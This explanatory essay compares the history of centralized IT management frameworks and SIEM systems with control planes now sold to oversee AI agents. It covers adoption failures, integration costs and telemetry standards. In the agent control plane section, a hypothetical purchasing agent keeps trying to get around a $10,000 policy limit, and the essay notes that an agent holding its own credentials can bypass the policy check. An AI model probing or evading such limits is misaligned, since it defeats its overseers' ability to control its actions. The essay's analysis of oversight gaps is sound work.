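# What the record of enterprise management frameworks predicts for AI agent oversight

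## What was centralized IT management, and what is being built to oversee AI agents?

Centralized IT management means monitoring and administering all of an organization's computers from one place. It became an industry in the 1990s, when large companies and government agencies bought software suites to manage the thousands of computers in their offices. In the 2000s, many of them added a second kind of central system, which collects logs from those machines and searches them for signs of attack. Software vendors are now selling a third kind, meant to oversee AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take many steps with limited human direction.

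These systems all follow much the same plan. Each machine or program sends information to a center, software there compares it with rules, and a person or another program responds. Organizations have about thirty years of experience using this plan for computers and very little using it for AI agents, so the older record is an obvious place to look for a forecast. How useful that record is depends on how alike the two cases are, and judging that requires knowing how the systems work.

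### From one mainframe to thousands of machines

For decades, a large organization did most of its computing on a mainframe, one big machine that a single staff managed with its manufacturer's tools. Cheaper computers ended that arrangement. According to IBM's 1996 technical paper *Systems Management in the Open Blueprint*, individual departments bought their own workstations and only later needed to connect them to everyone else's. The result was a network of products from many vendors, each with its own commands and its own way of reporting a fault.

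Network equipment also came from a mix of vendors. Around 1990, as Martin-Flatin recounts in *IP Network Management Platforms Before the Web* (1998), customers bought each router from whichever vendor had the best offer that day. Training staff on so many different devices and keeping them all running often cost more than the customers had saved.

IBM wrote that hardware and software made up only 15% of the cost of a distributed system over three to five years, while management and support made up the other 85%. The figure deserves some suspicion, since IBM attributed it to unnamed consultants' studies and was selling centralized management as the remedy. But it shows how IBM made its case to buyers, which was that a central system would pay for itself by reducing management and support costs.

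"Management" here meant nearly everything in IT except writing and running business applications. Staff had to install and update software, create user accounts, trace faults, watch performance and keep a list of what the organization owned. An organization could buy a separate product, called a point tool, for each job. Or it could buy an enterprise management framework, a suite such as Tivoli's TME or Computer Associates' Unicenter that was marketed as a way to manage all of its computers and networks from one console.

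Tivoli Systems, which former IBM employees founded in Texas in 1989, made the framework that people in the business took most seriously. IBM bought the company in 1996 for $743 million. According to a Tech Monitor profile about a year and a half later, Tivoli had only a couple of hundred customers, all large and rich. One Tivoli executive claimed to vet customers to make sure they could implement what they were buying.

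### How a framework worked

The design starts with a management agent, a small program on each machine that reports to the central system and carries out its commands. It is not an AI agent. In Tivoli's design, it could send the central system the machine's identifying details, performance figures and error messages. It could also enforce software licenses and request new software.

Management agents and the central server need a common language. For network equipment this was usually SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, an open standard that most vendors supported. Each device keeps a table of named values, such as the amount of traffic through one of its ports. The central server mostly collects these by polling, in which it requests values from every device at fixed intervals. Martin-Flatin gives five minutes as the typical interval for a company network, with perhaps two for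 an important router and 15 for a less important device. A device can also send an unprompted message, called a trap, when it detects something abnormal, such as a connection going down.

Traps are faster than polling, but their delivery is not guaranteed, and a device that crashes may send nothing at all. Operators therefore relied mainly on polling. The center receives no updates between polls, so a router that fails just after answering can look healthy on the operator's map for several minutes. Every later system of this kind has the same weakness.

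Administrators could use SNMP to send devices some commands as well as query them. The standard tables covered what all vendors could agree on, and Martin-Flatin notes that administrators could do only a fraction of what they could do by connecting to a device directly. For instance, most routers had lists of which traffic to let through, but no standard table covered those lists. Vendors filled the gap with their own tables and control screens, which they plugged into the central console, so the operator had a different window for each brand within one console.

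Frameworks tried to hide such differences altogether. Tivoli did this with objects, which in programming are bundles of data together with the operations that other software can call on them. Its software set up one object for every resource, user and piece of software on the network, and administrators worked by dragging and dropping these objects on a screen. The objects for a Unix server and a Windows PC could both offer an operation such as "install this program", and code behind each object turned the request into the commands that machine needed. Devices that supported only SNMP got a wrapper, an object that translated requests for them.

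Objects also let one administrator handle thousands of machines. IBM gives the example of a company whose sales, marketing and research staff each need different applications. The administrator describes each set of applications once, in a profile, and subscribes the sales workstations to the sales profiles. When a sales profile changes, the framework sends the change to every sales workstation, so nobody has to visit each machine. A new workstation receives everything in the profiles it subscribes to.

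Information also flowed back from the machines to the event console. Small programs on the machines, called event adapters, picked out error messages and other notable events, filtered them, and forwarded the rest to an event server. A single fault can produce many events. If a router fails and 200 computers sit behind it, the center may receive 201 events, of which only the router's matters. Event correlation is the attempt to identify that event automatically. IBM's manual defined a rule in Tivoli's console as a set of logical statements that let the server recognize relationships among events and run automated responses. In this example, a good rule would show the router's failure and suppress the other 200 events. According to *Event management products and best practices*, operators could use the web version of the console to acknowledge an event, close it, or run an automated task in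 response.

The US tax authority, the IRS, described a working installation in a 2005 privacy assessment, *Integrated Enterprise Systems Management Tivoli System*. Tivoli monitors on IRS computers corrected routine problems on the spot, passed unusual ones to the appropriate staff and escalated critical ones to the central console. Events from network devices, Windows servers and the software distribution system went into one database. The server checked each event against its rules and acted when the criteria matched. The installation also distributed IRS applications to service centers, computing centers and regional and district offices.

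The assessment form included a question about how the IRS would check the incoming data for completeness, and the answer was that this was difficult. The network protocol guaranteed delivery of whatever the monitors sent, but the technology offered no other verification. A monitor that had silently stopped would not have caused a transmission error.

### One list of everything

Coverage is the share of things needing oversight that the central system oversees. Measuring it requires an inventory, a list of everything there is to manage, and an incomplete inventory makes coverage look higher than it is. If 900 machines report to the central system and the inventory lists 1,000, coverage appears to be 90%. If the organization actually has 1,500 machines, coverage is 60%, but the console will not show the difference.

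By the 2000s most large organizations had several incomplete inventories, with separate ones kept by the purchasing department, the help desk, and each management product. The configuration management database, or CMDB, was meant to combine them. The idea came from ITIL, a set of recommended IT practices that the British government developed. A CMDB records each item (a server, a router, an application), the relationships between items, and often the history of faults and changes. The relationships are the useful part. Harry Butler, a manager at the defense electronics supplier EFW, told Network Computing, for its article *CMDBs* (2007), that an email server was "a lot more than just an Exchange server". Shutting it down for a repair also cut off the separate server that fed the executives' BlackBerry phones. With the relationships on record, Butler could see this before starting the repair.

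Vendors promised a "single source of truth", but the data stayed in many places. Network Computing's readers drew their configuration data from asset-management products, Visio drawings and diagrams made by hand. The usual answer was federation, in which the CMDB holds a little about each item and fetches the rest from other databases when needed. Federation requires reconciliation, which means working out when two databases are describing the same thing. If one tool lists a server by its name and another lists it by the hardware address of its network card, the organization appears to own two servers unless the records are matched.

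Six large vendors, including IBM, HP and Microsoft, set out to standardize the federation of configuration management databases (CMDBs). Their joint paper, *The Federated CMDB Vision* (Clark, Dublish and colleagues, 2007), said that federation often failed because the data sat in poorly integrated repositories. DMTF, the industry's standards body for systems management, published the standard in June 2009 as the *Configuration Management Database (CMDB) Federation Specification*. DMTF explains that a CMDB on the ITIL pattern, strictly speaking, holds the configuration that the organization has authorized, whereas a federated one can also hold what discovery software finds. A machine that somebody connected without permission appears only in the discovered data.

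### One log record in a SIEM

A framework mainly detects breakdowns. Attackers usually try not to break anything, at least at first, and the traces they leave are in logs, the records that operating systems, firewalls and applications keep of their own activity. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs from across an organization and raises alerts when they match detection rules. Exabeam's *Genius Guide to SIEM*, a vendor's handbook, credits the term to two analysts at the research firm Gartner, Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams, in 2005. The term combined two older kinds of product, one that stored logs long-term and reported on them, and another that correlated security events and sent notifications.

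Suppose somebody enters a wrong password on a Linux server. The server logs the time, the account name and the network address the attempt came from. A forwarding program on the server sends a copy to the SIEM if someone has set it up to do so. Organizations have to choose which logs to send because logs are bulky. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) with American and other partners, and devoted a companion document to which logs to collect first.

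The next step is parsing. A Windows server would record the same failed login as a numbered event, with different names for the same facts. The SIEM splits each record into common fields, such as time, user, source address and outcome, so that one rule can cover both machines. The Australian guidance calls this normalization and lists it first among the challenges. If a software update changes a log's format, the records may keep arriving while the parsed fields are wrong or empty, and rules that depend on those fields stop matching.

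Then the SIEM compares the record with its detection rules, which are standing queries that raise an alert whenever a log record matches their pattern. One wrong password means very little, so a sensible rule might raise an alert only when a login succeeds after 20 failures on the same account within five minutes. The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that investigates alerts. An analyst checks whose account it is, whether the address is familiar and what the account did next.

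It may have been an intruder guessing passwords, or a backup program that kept retrying an old password until somebody corrected it. If it was the backup program, the analyst closes the alert and may add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting about that program again. The exclusion saves work every night from then on, but it also lets an intruder who gets hold of the backup program's account guess passwords there without raising that alert.

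A SIEM in this basic form can only report. Many organizations add a second product, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which can act without waiting for a person, for example by disabling an account. The guidance aims for a SIEM that alerts whenever something is happening, and only then. It also warns, as iStart reported in *Security agencies team up in enterprise cybersec push*, that neither product is something to "set and forget", since both need skilled people for as long as they run.

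### The agent control plane

An agent control plane is a central product that registers an organization's AI agents, records what they do, applies policy to them and can stop them. The name comes from networking, where the data plane carries traffic and the control plane determines where it goes. IBM, which once sold the Tivoli framework as the way to manage a mixed collection of computers, now makes a similar case for mixed collections of AI agents in *What is an agent control plane?* Different teams build these agents with different tools, connect them to separate data and govern them by inconsistent rules.

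To oversee an AI agent that handles purchasing, someone first registers it in a catalog that lists its purpose, its owner and the tools it may use. The agent then gets an identity with its own credentials, so that its actions do not appear under the name of the employee who set it up. As it works, the control plane records what it does. If the agent asks the ordering system to buy $40,000 of laptops, the control plane checks the request against policy before the order goes through, finds a limit of $10,000, and refuses the request or passes it to a manager. If the agent keeps trying to get around the limit, an administrator can stop it, most simply by withdrawing its credentials.

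The policy check is the new part. Management frameworks detected most faults after they had happened, and a SIEM analyzes a login after it has taken place. IBM's control plane sits between the AI agent and the systems it uses, and applies the rules before an action runs. It can therefore stop a prohibited action in advance, but only if the request passes through it. If a developer has given an AI agent its own password for the ordering system for convenience, the agent can place an order without going through the check.

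Forrester, a research firm, and IBM differ on where such a product should sit. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* separates the software that builds AI agents, the software that coordinates their work and the software that oversees them. Forrester wants oversight kept outside the other two so that it still works when an AI agent or its platform behaves unpredictably. One of its precedents is Airbnb, where independent guardrails automatically halt an experiment if its measurements drift too far. IBM's version does much of the coordinating itself, including routing requests, handling errors and managing what AI agents remember between tasks. The control plane is harder to bypass when AI agents depend on it for their work, but it is then no longer independent of what it oversees, and a failure in it also stops the agents' work.

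Forrester described the existing products as early, uneven and mostly tied to one vendor's platform. But the agent control plane's design closely resembles those of its predecessors.

| | Enterprise management framework | SIEM | Agent control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it oversees | Computers, network devices, software, user accounts | Activity that leaves a log record | AI agents and their use of tools |
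| How something joins | Staff install a management agent or add the device to the polling list | Staff forward its logs and set up parsing | Staff register the AI agent and issue it an identity |
| What reaches the center | Status values and events | Log records | Records of actions, and requests to act |
| How trouble shows | Missed polls, correlation rules | Detection rules | Policy checks, monitoring |
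| What happens then | An operator or a rule sends a command | A SOC analyst investigates | The control plane refuses the action, or a person stops the AI agent |

### What "control" means

Sellers of all these systems promise control, which covers four separate abilities: knowing what exists, detecting what goes wrong, stopping it, and preventing it. A product can have one without the others. A CMDB on its own only records what exists, and a basic SIEM can detect an intrusion but can't act on it.

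Knowing what exists requires an accurate inventory that includes the things nobody authorized. Noticing a problem requires collecting the data and having someone read the alerts in time. Stopping something requires the center to have a working way to act on it while it is still running, and to do so before the harm is done. IBM's list of eight key capabilities for an agent control plane includes access control and policy enforcement but has no separate entry for halting an AI agent mid-task. Withdrawing the agent's access may have the same effect, depending on what it has already started.

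Prevention, by contrast, usually relies on a chokepoint, a service such as login that a machine or AI agent must use to work. It does not require anyone to notice anything or keep a complete inventory, because a login service that blocks all unknown accounts will block even a machine missing from the inventory.

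## How many organizations finished these projects, and how many gave them up?

A system provides none of these abilities until it is installed and people are using it, and many buyers of enterprise management frameworks in the 1990s never reached that stage. Nobody published a reliable count of these buyers. The surviving evidence is a Gartner estimate, in two versions that don't match, and a good deal of testimony from people who sold, bought or tested the products.

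### Gartner's two estimates

Gartner's figures on enterprise management packages were published in two versions. The South China Morning Post printed the harsher one, probably in mid-May 1998, judging by the article's number in the newspaper's online archive. In that version, Gartner estimated that customers had abandoned or were not using 60% of packages three years after installing them, and found that customers had still not fully installed 30% after three years. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Technology Is The Source Of Your Enterprise Management ROI ... Not!* reported that October that Gartner had found customers had not fully implemented 70% of packages three years after the project began.

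Abandonment is different from incompleteness, since a company may use half of a framework every day, or install all of it and then ignore it. The newspaper's and the journal's figures could therefore both be true. Take 100 packages. By the newspaper's figures, 60 are out of use and 30 are incomplete, and some may be both, so between 10 and 40 are complete and in use. The journal's figure leaves 30 fully implemented, which is within that range. It is also possible that somebody reversed a number, since 30 and 70 add up to 100.

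Gartner's method is not public, and neither article gives the number of customers Gartner asked or defines "fully" implemented. Saverio Merlo, who wrote the journal article, was head of marketing at Boole & Babbage, a rival vendor that stood to gain from the big frameworks' bad reputation. Computer Associates, which sold Unicenter, rejected the estimate. Its chief executive, Charles Wang, told the newspaper that Gartner "doesn't know anything about our customers" and employed marketing people instead of technical ones. The newspaper printed no competing figure from Wang.

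Merlo also cited a survey by International Network Services, a networking firm, in which no IT managers were "very satisfied" with what their management systems cost to own, and only 12% were "somewhat satisfied". Managers could be dissatisfied with the cost even if the system worked.

Many customers probably ended up somewhere between success and abandonment. In eWeek's *Tivoli Sings the Blues* (2001), Lee Schulz, a sales manager at the reseller Logical, described seeing companies implement "one-tenth of what they buy", getting lost in the complexity and settling for the most basic components. Like this account, Gartner's numbers are best read as a sign that unfinished projects were very common, not as a measurement of how common.

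Sales figures don't help narrow this down. In the same newspaper article, Gartner predicted that the market for this software would grow from $4.5 billion to $10 billion by 2000, so the firm that publicized the failures also expected customers to keep buying.

### The framework came back in pieces

By January 2001 the framework vendors were losing customers to single-purpose tools. IBM's chairman, Lou Gerstner, had publicly named Tivoli as one reason for falling revenue, and the head of one service company told eWeek that the framework business was "dead". Start-ups such as Micromuse and NetIQ were selling tools that could work alone or as part of a larger system.

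The vendors responded partly by changing their vocabulary. Musich (2006) recalled in *IBM and Tivoli 10 Years Later* that everyone in the business stopped using the word "framework". But Tivoli's general manager, Al Zollar, told Musich that IBM's products still relied on the framework technology "quite extensively". By then IBM had also bought Micromuse, and was making one of the point tools that had taken Tivoli's customers part of Tivoli.

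Much of the original idea had returned by 2004, though no vendor was willing to call its suite an enterprise management system. Cameron Sturdevant, who tested such products for a trade magazine, wrote in eWeek's *Enterprise Management Systems Finally Working* (2004) that suites like NetIQ's could monitor and manage a wide range of operating systems and applications.

Sturdevant thought the newer products worked better partly because networks had become simpler. The first frameworks had to support several incompatible network protocols, which often made them too complicated. By 2004 most companies ran everything over IP, the internet's protocol. Management agents also sent less traffic over slow long-distance lines and took less work to install and update. And customers could now buy software distribution or inventory separately and add other vendors' tools. In the 1990s Sturdevant had met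 a project manager at a major airline whose guide to deploying the software for the pilot project alone was nearly three inches thick.

This was an experienced tester's judgment, not supported by completion rates. Part of the improvement came from a lower standard of success. Sturdevant wrote that companies now often judged a project by whether it reduced the number of separate consoles their staff had to use. A company that went from nine consoles to four would meet that goal but still be far from managing everything from one place.

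The supermarket chain Raley's shows how hard it is to classify these projects as finished or abandoned. According to a Datamation article from around 2000, the 150-store chain had moved from a dial-up network to one that carried both voice and data, and it needed something to monitor the new network. It tried Tivoli and could not get it to work. It then tried a network management appliance from Peregrine Systems and found the features disappointing. Finally it installed four parts of Computer Associates' Unicenter, for network management, remote control, asset management and software delivery. These replaced a handful of single-purpose tools, while most buyers at the time were doing the opposite.

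Tom Jones, the chief information officer, said Raley's had been skeptical after "having been burned a couple of times". Unicenter had not disappointed so far, but Raley's had used it for less than a year, and Gartner's estimates were for packages after three years. A count of packages would include Tivoli at Raley's as a failure, even though Raley's itself had, for the moment, succeeded with Unicenter. When customers give up on one product and do better with another, a figure like Gartner's 60% overstates how many customers ended up with nothing.

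### Why so many projects stalled

Speaking to Musich in 2006, Zollar blamed Tivoli's lean years on the poor quality of the software's functions and said the biggest lesson was that quality matters. Engineers busy fixing faults could not move the products to newer web technology, so Tivoli fell further behind. Vendors seldom concede this much, but Zollar had a new version to sell, and describing the old one as flawed gave customers a reason to upgrade.

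In the Enterprise Systems Journal article, Merlo put most of the blame on the buyers. Merlo conceded that vendors had oversold their products, but argued that IT departments had started without a clear goal, overestimated their staff's skills and tried to standardize the whole company at once. The biggest problem, Merlo argued, was that they lacked settled procedures for the work they wanted to automate. One IT manager had told Merlo that automating disorganized work only made it more disorganized, and faster.

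Merlo's example of a better approach was TSR Wireless, whose transmitters used to stay broken for hours or days until customers complained. The company set out only to collect the alarms from all its transmitters in one place. This halved its telephone bill early on, which won support for the later phases. The story is believable, but Merlo chose it, and a vendor's marketing department has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that blames its customers.

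Raley's experience slightly supports Zollar's account, because the same company got a different result with a different product. But its staff had also learned from two failures, and they installed four selected packages instead of everything, as Merlo would have recommended.

In *From Control to Drift* (2000), a book of case studies of six large companies, including IBM, Claudio Ciborra and other researchers in Europe doubted that better products or better planning would have been enough. *From tool to Gestell*, an earlier paper by Ciborra and Hanseth (1998), gives the reasoning. No company builds its computing infrastructure from scratch. Anything new has to connect to the installed base, meaning all the equipment, software and habits already in place. Different groups control different parts of this base and want different things from it, and a part becomes harder to change as more people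 depend on it. Users also find their own ways of working, and designers make odd choices and then leave.

Ciborra and Hanseth call it drift when what people build and use departs from the plan. In their view, management can influence an infrastructure but can't fully design it. They recommended that companies "cultivate" what they had by building local systems that worked and connecting them with gateways, which are programs that translate between systems.

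*Hunting for the Treasure at the End of the Rainbow* (Hanseth and Braa, 1999) describes in detail how Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company that produced fertilizer, metals and oil, tried to give every office the same desktop software. Like a management framework, the project aimed to impose order from the center, and one senior manager wanted the infrastructure to be "100% standardized". The company chose Lotus products over Microsoft's. To win approval in 1994, before anyone installed the standard software, the project team had to let some groups keep Microsoft Excel and Word.

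The team also found during installation that the same software behaved differently on different machines, so it tried to standardize the operating system and then the office networks. It gave up on standardizing the PCs themselves because replacing most of them would have cost too much. The oil division adopted the Lotus package but kept using Microsoft's heavily, because it developed oil fields jointly with other companies. Whichever company ran a field chose the software for everyone working on it, and Norsk Hydro's headquarters could not overrule its partners.

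By April 1998 the standard had about 18,000 users. Support costs had fallen, but by less than planned, because the staff had to maintain several versions of the "same" package. Hanseth and Braa judged the project both a success and a failure.

That verdict points to a weakness in the theory, because nearly every large project drifts somewhat from its plan. Most executives would probably be pleased to reach 18,000 users. The Norsk Hydro case also contains a counterexample. The company's network ran over leased lines, radio and satellite links, and this variety caused no trouble because the internet's protocols worked on top of all of them. Sturdevant gave the dominance of those protocols as one reason central management had begun to work by 2004. A shared standard can therefore succeed if it is simple and requires little of the systems beneath it.

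The drift argument explains some things that the other two accounts leave out. If quality had been the whole problem, a well-made framework should have succeeded in its original, all-inclusive form. Instead, the frameworks came back as loosely connected parts, which is close to what Ciborra and Hanseth had recommended. The drift argument is also more worrying for buyers of agent control planes, because vendors can fix poor software but can't remove the older systems that a company's AI agents will have to work with.

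System administrators had their own reasons for not relying on central tools. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, a 2004 paper by Barrett, Maglio and Kandogan from IBM's research laboratory, drew on field studies of administrators and warned that managing complexity through automation could make their work harder. Administrators in large data centers at the time had plenty of vendors' consoles, but they kept writing scripts, short programs made of the commands they would otherwise type by hand.

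One reason was trust. A console might show a server as "running" only because the monitoring program had crashed and stopped updating the display, but an administrator who had written a script knew which command it ran and what the result meant. Scripts were also faster for repetitive work. An administrator could create 200 user accounts by running one script instead of filling in an on-screen form 200 times. And scripts fitted local practices, such as where the company kept its users' files, while a framework often required customization or a change of habits.

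Scripts could stop halfway and leave a system in an inconsistent state, and sometimes only one person knew how to maintain them. But they let staff get their work done outside the official system, even at companies that had finished installing it. Any survey would count those installations as completed projects.

### SIEM projects stalled too, but the systems stayed

In May 2017, Gartner's *Overcoming Common Causes for SIEM Solution Deployment Failures* reported similar trouble with SIEM, calling failed and stalled deployments common but giving no percentage. The evidence came from Gartner's conversations with its clients, and companies in difficulty may be more likely to call an adviser. The copy in circulation is a reprint by Rapid7, a security vendor that used it to promote its own products.

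Many of the clients had bought a SIEM before deciding what they wanted it to detect. Others had set no limits on the project or tried to do everything at once. Some sent in every log they could, which made the few useful records hard to find. Gartner called one version of this "collection first, usage never", because collecting everything takes years and the company has lost patience by the end. Others sent too little. A network sensor might report an attack on a server, but nobody could tell whether the attack had succeeded unless the SIEM also received the server's own logs.

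Logs were sometimes hard to get. Recording more activity adds load to a database server, so a company whose server was already close to its limit could not turn the logging on without slowing everything down. Staffing was another common obstacle. Gartner estimates that a midsize bank needs at least eight to ten people just to keep someone watching at all hours.

Gartner advised starting with five to seven specific things to detect and adding more later. Merlo had given much the same advice about frameworks in 1998. Gartner often found systems that had been "quietly gathering dust" since installation. Its diagnosis was similar to Merlo's, but it said more explicitly that inadequate technology was not the reason.

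Gartner frequently spoke with clients who were buying their second or third SIEM because the current one had not met their expectations. If the problem was planning and staffing, a new product would not fix it. Some of these buyers may have been in Raley's position, with a product that suited them badly, while others were probably about to repeat the same project. Gartner did not estimate how many belonged to each group, or how many companies gave up on SIEM altogether.

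Dissatisfied customers kept buying SIEMs, whereas dissatisfied framework customers had turned to point tools. In June 2024, Security Boulevard published *We Love What's Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!* by Anton Chuvakin, a longtime specialist in the field. He was commenting on a report by the vendor CardinalOps, which found that more than 18% of companies' detection rules were broken and would never raise an alert. Chuvakin found the problems familiar and said they had never stopped him from loving the technology.

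Companies had a practical reason to keep a SIEM even when it gave them few useful alerts. It held their logs in one place, and they needed to search those logs after a break-in. According to Gartner, a central log store cuts such a search from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A simpler product that only stores logs provides the same benefit, and Gartner recommended installing one before the SIEM.

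The other reason was that many companies had to keep logs whether or not they found them useful. Gartner named compliance as one of the two main motives for buying a SIEM, alongside detecting threats. Its examples were the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on companies' financial reporting, and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. A company that dropped its framework lost some money and convenience, but if it dropped its SIEM, it needed another way to satisfy its auditors.

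For this reason, the survival of SIEM is weak evidence that it worked as a security system. The basic compliance uses that Gartner described were to collect logs, keep them for the required time and occasionally produce a report on what users had done, and a SIEM can do all of that with almost nobody watching it. Gartner's examples include a company that uses its SIEM to produce card-security reports from 10 sources of logs, and a global bank with 30 people at three sites, handling 10 terabytes of logs a day. A survey of which companies have a SIEM would count both equally. If governments require companies to log what their AI agents do, agent control planes could become just as common and just as hard to drop, and the number of installations would be a very poor measure of how many AI agents anyone was supervising.

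## Why did connecting everything cost more than the software?

Buyers spent far more on fitting a management framework to their existing computers, networks and applications, and on keeping it working, than on the software itself. Much of that work involved connectors.

### One connector for every kind of system

A connector is software that translates a machine's data into the center's format, and the center's commands into ones the machine accepts. Tivoli's wrappers and event adapters were connectors, and so is the parser that lets a SIEM read a log. A connector depends on small details at both ends, such as the name of a field or the wording of an error message. If either vendor changes one in an update, the connector can fail even though its own code hasn't changed.

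If management products share no standard, each one may need a separate connector for every kind of system it manages. A company with 30 kinds of system and separate products for monitoring, software distribution, user accounts and backup would then need up to 30 × 4 = 120 connectors. With one shared standard, each kind of system and each product would need only one translator, for a total of 30 + 4 = 34.

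Repairs grow in the same way. Suppose every product gets one update a year that breaks its connectors. Without a standard, an update to one kind of system breaks four connectors and an update to one management product breaks 30, so the company faces 240 repairs a year, compared with 34 with the standard. In practice many updates break nothing, but the ratio is why a shared standard is attractive.

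A standard that covers only some of the functions saves much less. If it covers two of the four, the company needs 32 translators for those two and 60 separate connectors for the other two, or 92 in all. SNMP was such a standard. It was good for collecting basic readings but left most other jobs to each vendor's own tools.

Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, shows how the variety of technologies that justified a framework also made it expensive. According to Enterprise Systems Journal, its IT manager, Aaron Cheng, won approval for central management with a chart projecting that the technologies his staff looked after would grow from three to 39. Without automation, staff costs would have grown uncontrollably. But the same growth would raise the number of possible connectors for four management functions from 12 to 156. Cheng's project covered only one function, tracking and handling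 faults, and he was pleased with the result.

### What buyers paid

Gartner estimated that hardware and software made up as little as 5 to 20% of the total cost of a management system, and closer to 5% for complex ones. A $1 million purchase therefore implied a total of $5 million to $20 million. The rest went to planning, installation, customization, integration, training and outside consultants, and then to staff time and upgrades for as long as the system ran. This is another Gartner estimate with no public method, reported in an article by Merlo, the rival vendor's marketing chief. It covers much more than connectors, and the article does not give their share.

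The evidence for the other well-known ratio is even weaker. In a 2006 interview, Musich asked Tivoli's general manager, Zollar, whether customers still spent $3 or $4 on services for every dollar of license, as "it used to be said". Zollar avoided giving a number. He said that some industry reports would put the figure higher, and that most large customers had at least 500 web applications, so integrating anything required know-how. The ratio is trade lore, but it roughly agrees with Gartner's estimate. If a $1 million license needs $3 million to $4 million of services, the license is 20 to 25% of the bill before the company counts its own staff's time.

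Musich, a reporter who covered the industry, wrote that integration problems had stretched some Tivoli deployments to as long as 24 months, when Gartner was advising companies to consider alternatives if a project would take more than nine. Sturdevant, the tester who described the airline's three-inch guide to a pilot project, recalled in eWeek that large companies commonly had the vendor's employees working full time on site. These accounts show how bad a deployment could get, but they are little evidence of what the average one was like.

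The costs continued after installation. Jeffrey Kaplan of International Network Services told Merlo, for example, that tools for measuring network performance needed attention every day as machines were added, moved or changed. IT departments that bought them often ended up adding one or two full-time staff.

IBM had promoted central management by pointing out that hardware and software were only a small part of a distributed system's cost. Gartner estimated that they were also only a small part of the cost of a central management framework. A framework could still pay for itself, but a buyer who compared the expected savings with only the license fee was leaving out most of the cost.

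### Connected data could still be wrong

A device could be connected and still send bad data. Jack Haverty, who worked at Oracle in the early 1990s, once spent a day with a colleague writing scripts that put everything they could collect over SNMP into a database, so that they could compare and chart the behavior of Oracle's network with ordinary database tools. They found that some devices were sending data that was "quite obviously incorrect", and Haverty wondered whether anyone else had ever done more with the data than write it to a log file.

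Purvy (2022) replied to Haverty's account with a similar memory in *GOSIP & compliance*, a post to an internet history mailing list. He said companies bought OpenView, HP's popular network management product, and kept it by the door for the vice president to see, while the real operators used ping and traceroute, two simple commands for testing a connection. Both men were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and Purvy was partly joking. But Haverty's inference is a good one. Errors that obvious would probably not have survived if many customers had been relying on the numbers.

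### Parsers and the price of a log

SIEMs had the same problem with logs. Security products reported events in such different formats that each source needed its own parser, according to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A single parser may also have to handle many kinds of message. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) gives the example of a failed login over SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely, which might appear as "Failed password for root", as "authentication failure; user=root", or in other forms. The SSH logs used in the paper contained 98 kinds of message, and the Linux audit logs contained 496.

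A parser that misses one of these usually produces no error. The events are simply absent from the search results.

According to Luo and colleagues, Google's SIEM has roughly 1,000 parsers, and Google issues more than 200 parser updates a month, which takes more than 4,000 hours of engineers' time a year. That is about two full-time jobs, and all of Google's customers share the result. A big vendor can therefore make it cheap to connect popular products. It can't do much for an application that one company wrote for itself, so that company has to write and fix the parser alone.

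Each SIEM vendor used to have its own set of common fields, but an open set now exists, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon's cloud division, Splunk and IBM backed early on. It has more than 50,000 attributes. Luo and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from frequent mismatches between the fields in a log and those in the standard, not from the standard's size. Details get lost when the log is converted, and an analyst who needs them has to go back to the raw log.

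Many SIEM vendors also charge by the volume of data a customer sends. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per gigabyte, a firewall that writes 200 gigabytes a day would cost $36,500 a year to include, while a login server that writes one gigabyte a day would cost about $180. The price depends on the size of a log, regardless of its value to an investigator. Some of the largest logs, such as records of every network connection, matter mainly in the rare event that someone has to trace an intruder, so customers may be tempted to leave them out.

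Some security teams have regretted leaving logs out. *SIEM Secrets They Don't Tell You*, a CISO Tradecraft podcast episode with Anton Chuvakin and Alex Hurtado, describes incidents that companies missed because of "data rationing". It also describes SIEM projects costing tens of millions of dollars that turned into "log toilets", collecting data that nobody used. These are practitioners' stories, with no count of how often either happens. On unused data, Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 poll of security operations centers by the SANS Institute, a training organization, in which 42% of organizations sent all their data to a SIEM with no plan to retrieve or analyze it.

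### The shared standards for AI agents

AI agents have a better start than the computers of 1995 did, because their makers began agreeing on shared standards within a few years. Three of these standards matter most for oversight.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies already use to monitor ordinary software. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation and has start and end times and a set of named fields. Linked spans form a trace, which follows a request from one program to the next. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* sets standard names for recording the activity of AI models and agents, including model calls, agent steps, and input and output text. If an AI purchasing agent orders laptops, one trace could show the model call that led to the order, how much text the model processed, and the request to the ordering system.

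These conventions are not final. Greptime (2026), a database company, found that every version from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. It had published no official release there by August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The conventions were still unstable in October, according to the blog post *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), which warns that after a field is renamed, a dashboard that filters on the old name can miss data without any error.

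Products that advertise support for the conventions don't always follow them. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared and ranked 13 products and code libraries that produce this kind of data. Two replaced the standard field names with their own. Another used the right names but sent every number as text, so the receiving system had to convert the numbers before adding them up. Several newer frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and others followed the standard closely. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, called the ranking personal. When field names don't match, the dashboard shows zeros and no error. Those zeros may look like low activity, unlike Haverty's faulty SNMP readings, which were visibly wrong.

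More suppliers are now building the connection themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces from its Claude models and agents in OpenTelemetry's format. Like Google's parser library, this helps customers because one supplier does the work once for everybody.

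The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use tools and data, has spread very fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP programming kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users, but MCP is clearly in wide use.

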